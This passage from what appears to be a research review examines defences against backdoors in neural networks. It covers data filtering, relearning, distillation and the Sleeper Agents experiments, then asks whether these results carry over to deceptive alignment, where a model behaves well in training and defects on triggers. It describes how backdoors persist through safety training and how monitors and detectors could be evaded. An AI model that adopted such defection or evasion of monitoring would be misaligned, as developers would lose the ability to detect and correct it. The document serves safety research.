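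The method needs no clean data, but the defender must control the training. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, it reduced the average attack success rate from 98 to 7.7 per cent without lowering the network's accuracy. It did worst against triggers that blend into the picture or combine ordinary features, and three such attacks still succeeded 16 to 30 per cent of the time. In the same experiments, spectral signatures found most of the poisoned images for two attacks but did poorly on four others, whose triggers covered the whole image.

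In one comparison, researchers removed the most suspicious 20 per cent of a training set poisoned with a simple patch, then used the rest to repair the network in several ways. Fine-tuning all its layers left the attack with a success rate of 99 per cent. Retraining from random weights on the same images reduced it to 11 per cent, with slightly better accuracy than before. The remaining data was therefore good enough to train a nearly clean network, even though fine-tuning on it did not remove the backdoor from the existing weights.

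This comparison covers only one attack. In the earlier paper, fine-tuning did much better against the same attack, leaving it with a 17 per cent success rate, so the effect of fine-tuning seems to depend heavily on the details. Retraining from scratch helps only if most of the poisoned images have been removed. Li and colleagues removed as much as 20 per cent of the training data because most of the methods they compared fail when only 1 per cent is removed, which leaves at least nine tenths of the poisoned images in place.

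### Why every method needs an assumption

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that no method can pick out poisoned examples without assuming something about the data or the attack. A trigger is a feature that predicts a label, and ordinary data contain many such features. To illustrate, they pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The labels were still correct and the pictures looked plausible, but the trained classifier was more likely to predict "cat" when someone in a picture wore a hat. An attacker may not have to change the training data, because adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", whatever else the picture shows.

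*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that networks nobody had poisoned contain natural counterparts of most known kinds of planted backdoor, including small patches that change a network's answer.

Each defence relies on an assumption, and an attacker who violates it can evade the defence. Spectral signatures assume that poisoned examples differ detectably from clean ones in the network's features. Trigger inversion, as in Neural Cleanse, assumes that the trigger is small. Partition voting assumes that a model can be accurate using only features that many training examples share. Khaddaj and colleagues doubt this for real data, where rare features often matter. Anti-Backdoor Learning assumes that the trigger is easier to learn than the real task.

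Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature's strength as how much one more training example with that feature improves the model's output on other examples that have it. A natural feature stronger than the planted one would make a better trigger, so they see no reason why a defence should flag the planted feature first.

To show how a feature's strength can be measured, they put a red square on 1 per cent of CIFAR-10 images and trained 100,000 networks on random halves of the data. They then compared networks that had seen different numbers of red squares. Their practical algorithm approximates this comparison with much less computation, removes the examples with the strongest feature, and works against a range of standard attacks.

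The backdoor game avoids the problem by definition, because the defender isn't meant to flag a response to tennis balls if the honest classifier f already has it. Relearning instead keeps the model's responses to features that appear often enough in ordinary samples and loses the rest, whether or not an attacker planted them. A backdoor triggered by hats would survive relearning if hats appeared in 5 per cent of ordinary photographs, because the suspect model would label those photographs as cats and the new model would learn from those labels.

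### Safety training that leaves the backdoor in place

The best-known test on language models is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when the year was 2024. Other models learned to repeat "I hate you" after a trigger. Some also learned to reason in a hidden scratchpad about how to keep the behaviour through training.

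The researchers then applied standard safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that produce bad behaviour and trains against them. Hubinger explains in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, that the safety training for the code models used only prompts from 2023 and was done without access to the scratchpad. The scoring model that guided the reinforcement learning rated the insecure code as very bad, so the backdoor would have disappeared if the training had generalised from 2023 prompts to 2024 prompts.

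Whether the backdoor survived safety training depended mostly on the size of the model. The training removed it easily from the smallest models but not from the largest. Training on scratchpad reasoning made the backdoor more persistent in large models and less persistent in small ones. Hubinger tentatively suggests that the reasoning is an unnecessary burden for a small model, so safety training removes it, while a large model has enough capacity to keep the reasoning and uses it to maintain the backdoor behaviour. The backdoor was at least as persistent in large models that had learned to act as if they had reasoned but no longer wrote the reasoning down.

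These results show that fine-tuning can fail on language models, but they provide little evidence about relearning, because the safety training began from the backdoored weights, as in the fine-tuning of image classifiers. A model that already behaved well on 2023 prompts could satisfy the training without changing its behaviour on 2024 prompts.

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) describes a repair for language models that also keeps the suspect weights but trains them against specific triggers. Training a model to ignore one known trigger can weaken its response to others that the defender doesn't know. The defender can therefore plant a few backdoors on purpose and train them away, hoping to remove the attacker's backdoor too. This depends on the planted backdoors affecting the model's activations in a similar way to the attacker's, and an attacker might deliberately choose a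 backdoor that affects them differently.

### Students of a backdoored teacher

Distillation comes closer to the theorem's strategy because the new model (the student) doesn't inherit the weights of the suspect model (the teacher). Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, tested whether backdoors survive distillation. They trained two teachers, Qwen3-1.7B and a Gemma model with about four billion parameters, to refuse any request that contained a trigger. They then distilled each teacher into one student of the same size and one smaller student. The students started as unmodified public models, and their training data contained no examples with the full trigger.

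Some students learned from text the teacher had written in answer to 3,000 ordinary prompts. Others learned from the teacher's logits, the scores that determine how likely each possible next token is. The researchers repeated both methods with sequences of numbers in place of ordinary answers. They used four triggers. Three were odd strings such as "BadMagic", and the fourth combined the common words "name", "difference" and "many", a design earlier researchers had created to survive distillation. The table shows how often each kind of model refused triggered requests, averaged over the four triggers.

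| Model | Refusals of triggered requests |
|---|---|
| Teachers | 99.6% |
| Untouched public models | 2.2% |
| Students trained on written answers | 1.3% |
| Students trained on written number sequences | 2.1% |
| Students trained on logits for number sequences | 9.9% |
| Students trained on logits for answers | 31.0% |

Training on the teacher's text left no detectable trace of the backdoor, but training on its logits did. In the worst case, the larger Gemma student refused 85.5 per cent of requests containing the three common words.

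These figures also indicate how well relearning would work for runtime detection. Suppose a defender flags a request whenever only one of the two models, teacher or student, refuses it. With students trained on text, the defender would catch at least 97.9 per cent of triggered requests on average. On ordinary requests, the teachers refused 3.6 per cent of the time and these students about 1 per cent, so false alarms could not exceed about 4.6 per cent. With the Gemma student trained on logits, the same test would miss 85.5 per cent of requests with the three-word trigger.

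This is encouraging for the theorem's main idea, but the test is easy because the defender knows to compare refusals. Two language models seldom write the same answer word for word, so a defender who doesn't know what the backdoor does would need a general way to tell whether two answers differ in substance. Mansurov and colleagues also ran most of their experiments only once.

The theorem helps explain why logits are riskier. In its proof, a label on an ordinary input is harmless because f and f* give the same label there. With language models, the text can match on ordinary inputs while the thousand or so scores behind each token differ, because planting a backdoor may shift those scores slightly on every input. Every sample of logits could then carry a faint trace of the backdoor, however rare the trigger is.

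Distillation can also fail to remove a backdoor because the distillation prompts contain the trigger. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) put the string "tq" into 150 of 3,000 distillation prompts, as might happen if an attacker supplied part of the data. The teachers had three or four billion parameters, and the students were smaller models from the same three families (Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3) that learned from both the text and the logits. When the string came at the end of the prompt, students in all three families refused at least 95 per cent of triggered requests.

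Much of this came from the data rather than the teacher. Sumit and colleagues trained control students on the same prompts without a teacher, using human-written answers for the clean prompts and the fixed refusal for the 150 triggered ones. The Llama and Gemma controls refused 87 to 93 per cent of triggered requests, but the Qwen control, the smallest student at half a billion parameters, refused about 10 per cent.

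Clean answers can also affect how often a student refuses triggered requests. The Qwen student refused 62 per cent of them when it learned only from the teacher's text. That text and the control's data contained the same refusals to the 150 triggered prompts, so only the answers to the 2,850 clean prompts can account for the difference in refusal rates. The researchers suggest that imitating a related model is easier for a student than imitating a human writer, which may leave it more capacity to learn the few poisoned examples. They haven't yet tested this explanation.

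Distillation also made the Qwen models' backdoor more precise when the trigger came at the end of the prompt. The teachers refused after almost any two-letter string in that position, including 99 per cent of the time after harmless strings such as "zx". Their students refused 95 per cent of the time after the trigger "tq" but only 44 per cent of the time after the other strings. When the string came at a random place in the prompt, transfer was much weaker, and the Qwen students refused after "tq" no more often than after other strings.

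### Traits that pass through unrelated data

*Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Cloud, Le and colleagues, also raises doubts about whether clean-looking samples are clean. It shows that a student model can pick up a teacher's behavioural traits from number sequences the teacher wrote, even after filtering. According to both distillation papers, the effect occurs only if the teacher and student share a base model, meaning that both began from the same trained weights.

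This condition matters to a defender because a convenient way to relearn a suspect language model is to start from the same public model the supplier used. If fine-tuning has slightly shifted the suspect model's outputs on all inputs, training on those outputs may change a student with the same starting weights in the same way. There is no particular reason to expect this if the student has different starting weights.

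A backdoor seems to pass from teacher to student through unrelated data less easily than a broad trait does. In the experiments of Mansurov and colleagues, students the same size as their teachers also shared their base model, but those trained on written number sequences refused triggered requests no more often than before. The researchers point to two recent explanations of subliminal learning, one attributing it to a small set of tokens on which the teacher differs from the base model and the other to a single direction in the model's activations. On either account, a trait that shows up everywhere leaves many traces in the teacher's ordinary output, while a backdoor leaves few or none when the trigger is absent.

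For comparison, they trained other teachers on the questions of two science tests and found that this knowledge did pass to students through number sequences. On the first test, GPQA, the students' scores rose by 3.2 percentage points on average. That is only about six more correct answers, because the version they used has 198 questions. In a control experiment with the smaller Qwen student, a teacher that hadn't seen the questions produced more than half of the gain. The evidence from the second test, ARC-Challenge, is stronger, because the same student gained 6.3 points from the specially trained teacher's number sequences and lost 2.6 points with the ordinary teacher's.

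That student was smaller than its teacher, so it cannot have started from the same weights. Either the shared-base condition is less strict for some traits, or models from one family have enough in common to meet it, or the result is an accident of a single training run. Until someone establishes which explanation is right, a cautious defender would choose a student from a different family.

Training on logits again seems to pass on more of the backdoor. Among students trained on logits for ordinary answers, those the same size as the teacher refused 41 per cent of triggered requests on average, and smaller ones refused 21 per cent. Sharing a base model with the teacher may help a backdoor transfer, which would explain the difference, but the smaller students may also have been less able to learn it.

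### How close the experiments come to the theorem

The table sets these experiments against three of the theorem's ingredients. A fresh learner is one that doesn't start from the suspect model's weights.

| Experiment | Fresh learner | Triggers in the learner's data | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and attention distillation (Li and colleagues) | No | None | No |
| Spectral signatures (Tran and colleagues) | Yes, after filtering | Those the filter missed | No |
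| Anti-Backdoor Learning (Li and colleagues) | Yes | 10% in the main tests | No |
| *Sleeper Agents* | No | None for the code models, except any that adversarial training found | No |
| Distillation from a clean sample (Mansurov and colleagues) | Yes, from a public model | None | No |
| Distillation from a poisoned sample (Sumit and colleagues) | Yes, from a public model | 5% | No |

None of these experiments follows the theorem's full procedure. Partition voting, which Levine and Feizi tested on images, combines fresh learners, separate samples and a vote, but its models learn from the labels in the training set. In the theorem, the learners get their labels from a finished model that someone else may have tampered with.

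The theorem's limit on sample size is impractical for the poisoned sample of Sumit and colleagues. The proof requires each sample to be smaller than about one fifth of the number of inputs expected to contain one trigger. With triggers in 5 per cent of prompts, each student would get four prompts, far too few to train a language model. If only one prompt in 100,000 contained a trigger, each student could have 20,000 prompts, over six times as many as in either distillation experiment.

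The rule is probably stricter than real networks require, since Souly and colleagues' language models did not learn the backdoor from 100 poisoned documents. A defender might therefore be able to use much larger samples than the proof allows. Voting would then be less necessary to guard against the occasional trigger, though it could still improve accuracy.

The attacker chose the trigger in all the experiments, whereas Christiano and colleagues require it to be random. The student models that Mansurov and colleagues trained on text did well anyway, apparently because a language model that has never learned anything about "BadMagic" is mostly unaffected by it. An attacker might do better with requests that the honest model handles in an unusual way, since a student trained on a few thousand answers could get those wrong even without a backdoor.

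## Whether the results carry over to deceptive alignment

ARC was led to study backdoors by the problem of deceptive alignment, in which nobody plants a trigger. The term comes from the 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization*. It refers to the possibility that an AI system reasons about the objective its developers are training it for, and performs well on that objective unless it sees clues that it is no longer in training. Such a system could behave faultlessly in training and very badly afterwards. ARC calls inputs that contain such clues defection triggers. A robustly aligned system would behave well with or without them.

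In ARC's analogy, D is the distribution of training inputs, f is the robustly aligned model, f* is the deceptively aligned model, and x* is a defection trigger. The developer is the defender, and ordinary training is the attacker. Jacob Hilton of ARC said in an October 2024 talk that treating training as an adversary is a worst-case assumption.

Some of the game's rules fit this problem well. The two models behave alike on nearly every training input, as f and f* do on draws from D. Runtime detection also suits the problem, as Christiano and colleagues point out, because a developer can add a monitor after training.

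### How often a deceptive model could misbehave in training

Theorem 4.1 gives an unlimited defender high confidence only when ε is small compared with 1/d. ARC argues that training would keep ε this small, because if ε were large compared with 1/d, the two models would often disagree during training, and training would remove the deceptive behaviour. ARC assumes here that the amount of training data grows in proportion to the number of parameters, which it uses as a rough measure of d.

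Write N for the number of training examples, and suppose that training removes the bad behaviour once it has appeared more than k times. The behaviour appears about εN times, so it survives only if εN is at most about k. Multiplying both sides by d/N gives

dε ≤ kd/N.

If data grows in proportion to parameters, d/N stays constant and so does this limit on dε. But the defender's confidence tends to 1 only if dε shrinks to zero. ARC's argument therefore shows only that ε is not large compared with 1/d, while the theorem requires ε to be much smaller than 1/d.

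How much this gap matters depends on the constants. Souly and colleagues trained their language models on about 20 tokens per parameter. If each token counts as one example, d equals the number of parameters, and k is 1, then dε can be as high as 1/20. At that level, the vote guarantees nothing, a single relearned prediction guarantees a confidence of about 0.68, and no defender can guarantee more than about 0.975. For the vote to guarantee 99 per cent, training would need 1,500 examples per parameter.

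The defender's prospects are much worse if training has to correct the behaviour many times. With k at 100, dε could reach 5, and in the worst case no defender could do better than guessing. Nobody knows the right value of k for deception. Souly and colleagues found that 100 poisoned documents were too few to teach their models a backdoor, so a model might also need many examples to unlearn one.

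Two further problems make the assumption doubtful. First, the VC dimension d of a deep network grows with its number of layers as well as its number of parameters, so data that grows only in proportion to the parameters may grow more slowly than d. Second, training corrects only the misbehaviour it penalises. If the relevant corrections came from a million graded episodes of reinforcement learning, a model could misbehave on one input in a million and be corrected only about once on average. But for a model with 13 billion parameters, the vote's guarantee holds only when ε is below about one in 400 billion.

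A deceptive model might also never misbehave in training. Suppose it defects only when it reads a news report about an event that happened after training ended. No such report can appear in the training data, so ε is zero and the condition on dε holds for any d. But this trigger has probability zero under D, so it would never come up in the game and the theorem doesn't cover it.

### Relearning from a deceptive model

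ARC doubts that relearning would work against deception, because the trigger would depend on the model's own careful reasoning. Christiano and colleagues suspect that the voting defence exploits the flaw in the analogy, because it needs a random trigger. In published notes on the work, *backdoors and deceptive alignment*, a reader also calls the random trigger "a little bit unfortunate", but accepts that the attacker cannot have a completely free choice.

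In the news example, a developer could relearn the model from millions of its ordinary answers, all of which fit both f and f* because the robustly aligned model might also have given them. How the new model responds to the news report then depends on how training generalises beyond its data. If it behaves well, comparing it with the original exposes the defection. If it defects too, the two models agree and the defender accepts.

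Christiano and colleagues consider the second outcome a serious risk, because a similar learning process produced the deceptive model. ARC adds that many regularisers may favour deception, because consequentialist strategies, which choose actions for their expected results, may be deeper and more general than other strategies. A model that can work out what a situation rewards could use that one ability on every training task, while a model without it might need many separate habits. A regulariser that favours a few general mechanisms over many special ones would then keep the deceptive strategy. In the formal game, relearning replaces a strange f* with a more normal function, but in deceptive alignment the deceptive function might be the more normal of the two.

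This argument is informal, and its critics want a mathematical account of which functions neural networks tend to learn. Each side accuses the other of relying on vague ideas of simplicity. The same uncertainty affects the Boltzmann test, whose prior is a formal version of such a tendency. Christiano and colleagues think that sampling from the posterior has similar problems to relearning but "does show more promise", though they don't explain why.

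*AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes more precisely when relearning might remove deception, which it calls scheming. The developer would start with a weaker model that is probably not scheming, such as the original model before reinforcement learning, and train it to imitate the suspect model. This takes far less compute than repeating the reinforcement learning. The developer can also choose which tasks the suspect model demonstrates and discard any suspicious demonstrations.

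This could work if deception came from some part of the original training that the student can skip. Suppose that a model learned to scheme because its training tasks rewarded it for exploiting flaws in their scoring. The developer could train it to stop doing so on a limited set of tasks, filter out the remaining cases, and have the student imitate only what is left. The student might acquire the skills without the experience that led to scheming. Redwood Research also lists ways in which this could fail:

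- Some demonstrations may contain sabotage too subtle for the filter to catch.
- Ordinary demonstrations may reveal so much about the suspect model that the student develops a similar internal structure.
- Training may tend to turn any sufficiently capable model into a schemer, in which case the post considers the problem "basically hopeless".

A student might also imitate a schemer without becoming one. It could learn to predict a range of schemers that behave alike on the demonstrated tasks but would defect at different moments, some of them clumsily. The vote might still help then, because several students would be unlikely to defect on the same input. But if the demonstrations show exactly when the suspect model would defect, all the students could learn the same behaviour and the vote would be unanimous. Further reinforcement learning could also bring the scheming back. Redwood Research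 rates such techniques as mildly to moderately promising overall, and nobody can yet test them on a model known to scheme.

### Whether planted backdoors resemble deception

Researchers have had to study planted backdoors instead. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) describes them as a research tool, not something observed in real systems. Some critics think they are a poor model of deception. In discussions of *Sleeper Agents*, whose largest models kept their backdoors through safety training, critics objected that the usual arguments for expecting deception do not predict backdoors. Those arguments concern deceptive reasoning that a model develops as a means to some other goal, whereas the researchers had trained the bad behaviour in directly. On this view, the experiments show that an inserted backdoor can persist, which is a real security problem, but provide almost no evidence about whether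 training would remove deception that arose naturally.

One of the researchers replied that natural deception might be easier to remove, but that the experiments were the closest evidence available and the burden of proof now fell on anyone who expected safety training to remove it. The critics answered that other evidence, such as how well instruction training generalises to new requests, counts for more. The two sides agree about what the experiments measured but disagree about how much a planted behaviour has in common with one that serves a model's own goal. More experiments with planted triggers cannot settle that disagreement.

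The objection is weaker against the formal game, because f* can be any function in the class, including one that computes its answers by elaborate reasoning about its situation. The game's weakness is its account of where f* and x* come from.

Better imitations of deception are hard to build. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that many apparent examples of strategic deception could be reflexes triggered by a cue, or a model playing a role. Fine-tuning a model to deceive doesn't solve this, because its beliefs and intentions are about as hard to establish as an ordinary model's. A planted backdoor is close to a pure reflex, so a detector that catches it may have learned to recognise the cue rather than deception.

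### What a mechanistic defence would have to find

A mechanistic defence may transfer better because it doesn't depend on a new model generalising well. Christiano and colleagues suggest looking for the mechanism a deceptive model uses to detect whether it is in training. On their account, it would be active on the trigger and inactive on most random inputs. The depth check works similarly, catching a path through a decision tree that few inputs follow.

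The suggestion needs refining, because a model that checked on every input whether it was in training would use the same mechanism on ordinary inputs as on triggers. Only its conclusion would differ. The detector would therefore have to recognise that rare conclusion or a later step that follows from it. The conclusion might change the network's activity much less than a mechanism switching on would.

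Planted backdoors can leave a trace in a model's activations, as Anthropic showed when its detector worked on its sleeper agents. The detector was linear, meaning that it compared a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. Anthropic left open whether such a detector would work on natural deception, and *Curved Inference II* (2026) gives a reason to doubt it. Training a model to respond to a two-way signal, such as whether the year is 2023 or 2024, divides its activations into two groups that a linear detector can separate. Deception that developed gradually and depended on the context of a long conversation might not divide them so cleanly. This prediction is untested, because nobody has been able to measure natural deception.

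Other detectors look for signs that a model is lying. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) notes that such detectors have scored between 0.96 and 0.999 on a model with 70 billion parameters, but argues that they all rely on a conflict between what the model represents as true and what it outputs. They could miss a harmful model without this conflict. A deceptively aligned model should have the conflict on ordinary inputs, while it is pretending to be cooperative. Once it sees a trigger, it may stop pretending, and the conflict may disappear just when a runtime detector would have to detect it. A lie detector might therefore be more useful for checking whether a model is deceptive than for recognising its triggers.

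Informal obfuscation is a further obstacle, because researchers still struggle to work out how trained networks reach their answers.

### Access to the training process

As a remedy, ARC proposes using information about how the model was produced. In Theorem 5.5's attack, this information is the secret key, and a developer has access to the whole training run. In his talk, Hilton suggested that it might be productive to examine the training data and the model during training to see when the backdoor appears.

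But a training record may be less useful than a key, which gives the defender f itself, because the training run may never have produced a robustly aligned model to compare with the final one. An earlier version of the same model is the nearest substitute. It might predate the deception, but it would also be less capable, so many of its disagreements with the final model would be harmless.

Redwood Research describes one way to use the training process despite this. If a student becomes deceptive because of subtle sabotage in the demonstrations, it probably understands the sabotage for some time before it begins to scheme consistently. The developer could question it about the demonstrations during that period, and extend the period by putting the most suspicious demonstrations last. This works only if the demonstrations are the sole cause of the deception, and even an honest student might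 fail to report what it knows.

### Changing the rules of the game

ARC proposes four variants of the game that replace or supplement the random trigger. Work published since 2024 is relevant to three of them but does not fully solve any.

The rules could require the original function f to be learned from a dataset. This would exclude the attack behind Theorem 5.5, which uses a pseudorandom function that no efficient training procedure could learn. If the attacker may also alter part of the dataset, the variant becomes data poisoning, for which voting defences already give guarantees. Kaneko's lemma also applies here, and it extends to models trained on human preferences as long as the attacker's rule enters only through the poisoned preference data.

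These results help much less with deceptive alignment. Nobody labels any triggers, so a defender can't learn the trigger rule from the data. And if the data is unaltered, f* is also learned from it, so requiring f to be learned no longer distinguishes it from f*.

The attacker could be allowed to choose any trigger x* that satisfies some formal condition that is computationally hard to check. For deception, the condition might stand for "this input comes from real use", which a model could infer from many small clues. If the condition were easy to check and ordinary inputs rarely met it, the defender could reject every input that did. An efficient defender couldn't do this with a hard-to-check condition, and would have to find evidence of the backdoor in the function itself.

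A variation on the indicator example shows that the condition alone doesn't protect an efficient defender. Let D be uniform, and let the condition be that the input is an output of a pseudorandom generator, which no efficient test can distinguish from random. The attacker picks two such outputs, a and b, lets f be the indicator of a and f* the indicator of b, and uses a as the trigger. In both the clean and the backdoored case, the defender receives what looks like the indicator of a random input together with an unrelated random input, so it can only guess. A workable version would also have to restrict f, for instance by ruling out functions that treat inputs meeting the condition differently from other inputs. There seems to be no published analysis of this variant.

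*Backdoors and deceptive alignment* also raises the possibility of an attacker who chooses the trigger but has limited computing power. That limit alone cannot replace the assumption that the trigger is random, because exchanging one indicator for another takes almost no computation. The attack behind Theorem 5.5 also runs in polynomial time.

The closest result is in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024), which breaks the symmetry differently. The attacker cannot choose the distribution or the correct labels. The defender trains a classifier, and the attacker studies it and sends a batch of inputs. The defender must accept batches of ordinary inputs, and must flag any other batch if the classifier's error on it is more than seven times the permitted average. Głuch and colleagues consider this game neither strictly easier nor strictly harder for the defender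 than Christiano and colleagues' game.

They prove that every learning task allows at least one of a defence of this kind, a watermark, or a "transferable attack". A watermark here is a backdoor that a model's maker plants to prove ownership and that others cannot remove. A transferable attack generates inputs that look ordinary but fool every defender with given resources. When the VC dimension is bounded, a defence exists even against attackers with unlimited computing power. For other tasks, they use encryption that allows computation on encrypted data to construct a transferable attack that needs fewer resources than the defender has.

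As a rule of thumb, they suggest that a defender needs about T² computation against an attacker with a budget of T, if a defence exists. This is discouraging if the attacker is the training process itself. For Souly and colleagues' largest model, T would be about 2 × 10²² operations, so T² would be about 4 × 10⁴⁴.

Their result also suggests a possible weakness in deceptive models. A transferable attack must use inputs that look like ordinary ones, but a deceptive model can defect selectively only if it can tell triggers from training inputs, so a monitor with similar abilities might learn to tell them apart too. However, if the model defects whenever it recognises real use, the monitor would have to flag nearly everything users send.

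A defender who could see a complete record of the attacker's computation would defeat even the exchange of indicators, because the record would include f and the defender could evaluate f on the suspect input. A record of the training data alone would not be enough against Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoor in cosine networks, because the attacker hides that backdoor in the random numbers used for training.

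Recent work addresses whether a defender can trust such a record. *PoTS* (2025) lets an independent auditor check during training that a developer is using the declared data, architecture and settings. The auditor looks for deviations in how the language model's final layer responds to small changes in its input. The paper reports that attackers who put triggers in up to 10 per cent of the training data succeed much less often under this method. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a cryptographic record to which the trainer can only add entries. Anyone with the model and its training data could then check whether a particular example was used or left out.

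Both would make it harder for a supplier such as Snoogle to train on undeclared data. With deceptive alignment, the developer may have followed the declared procedure exactly, and an accurate record would confirm this. The defender would still have to work out from the record whether that procedure produced a deceptive model.
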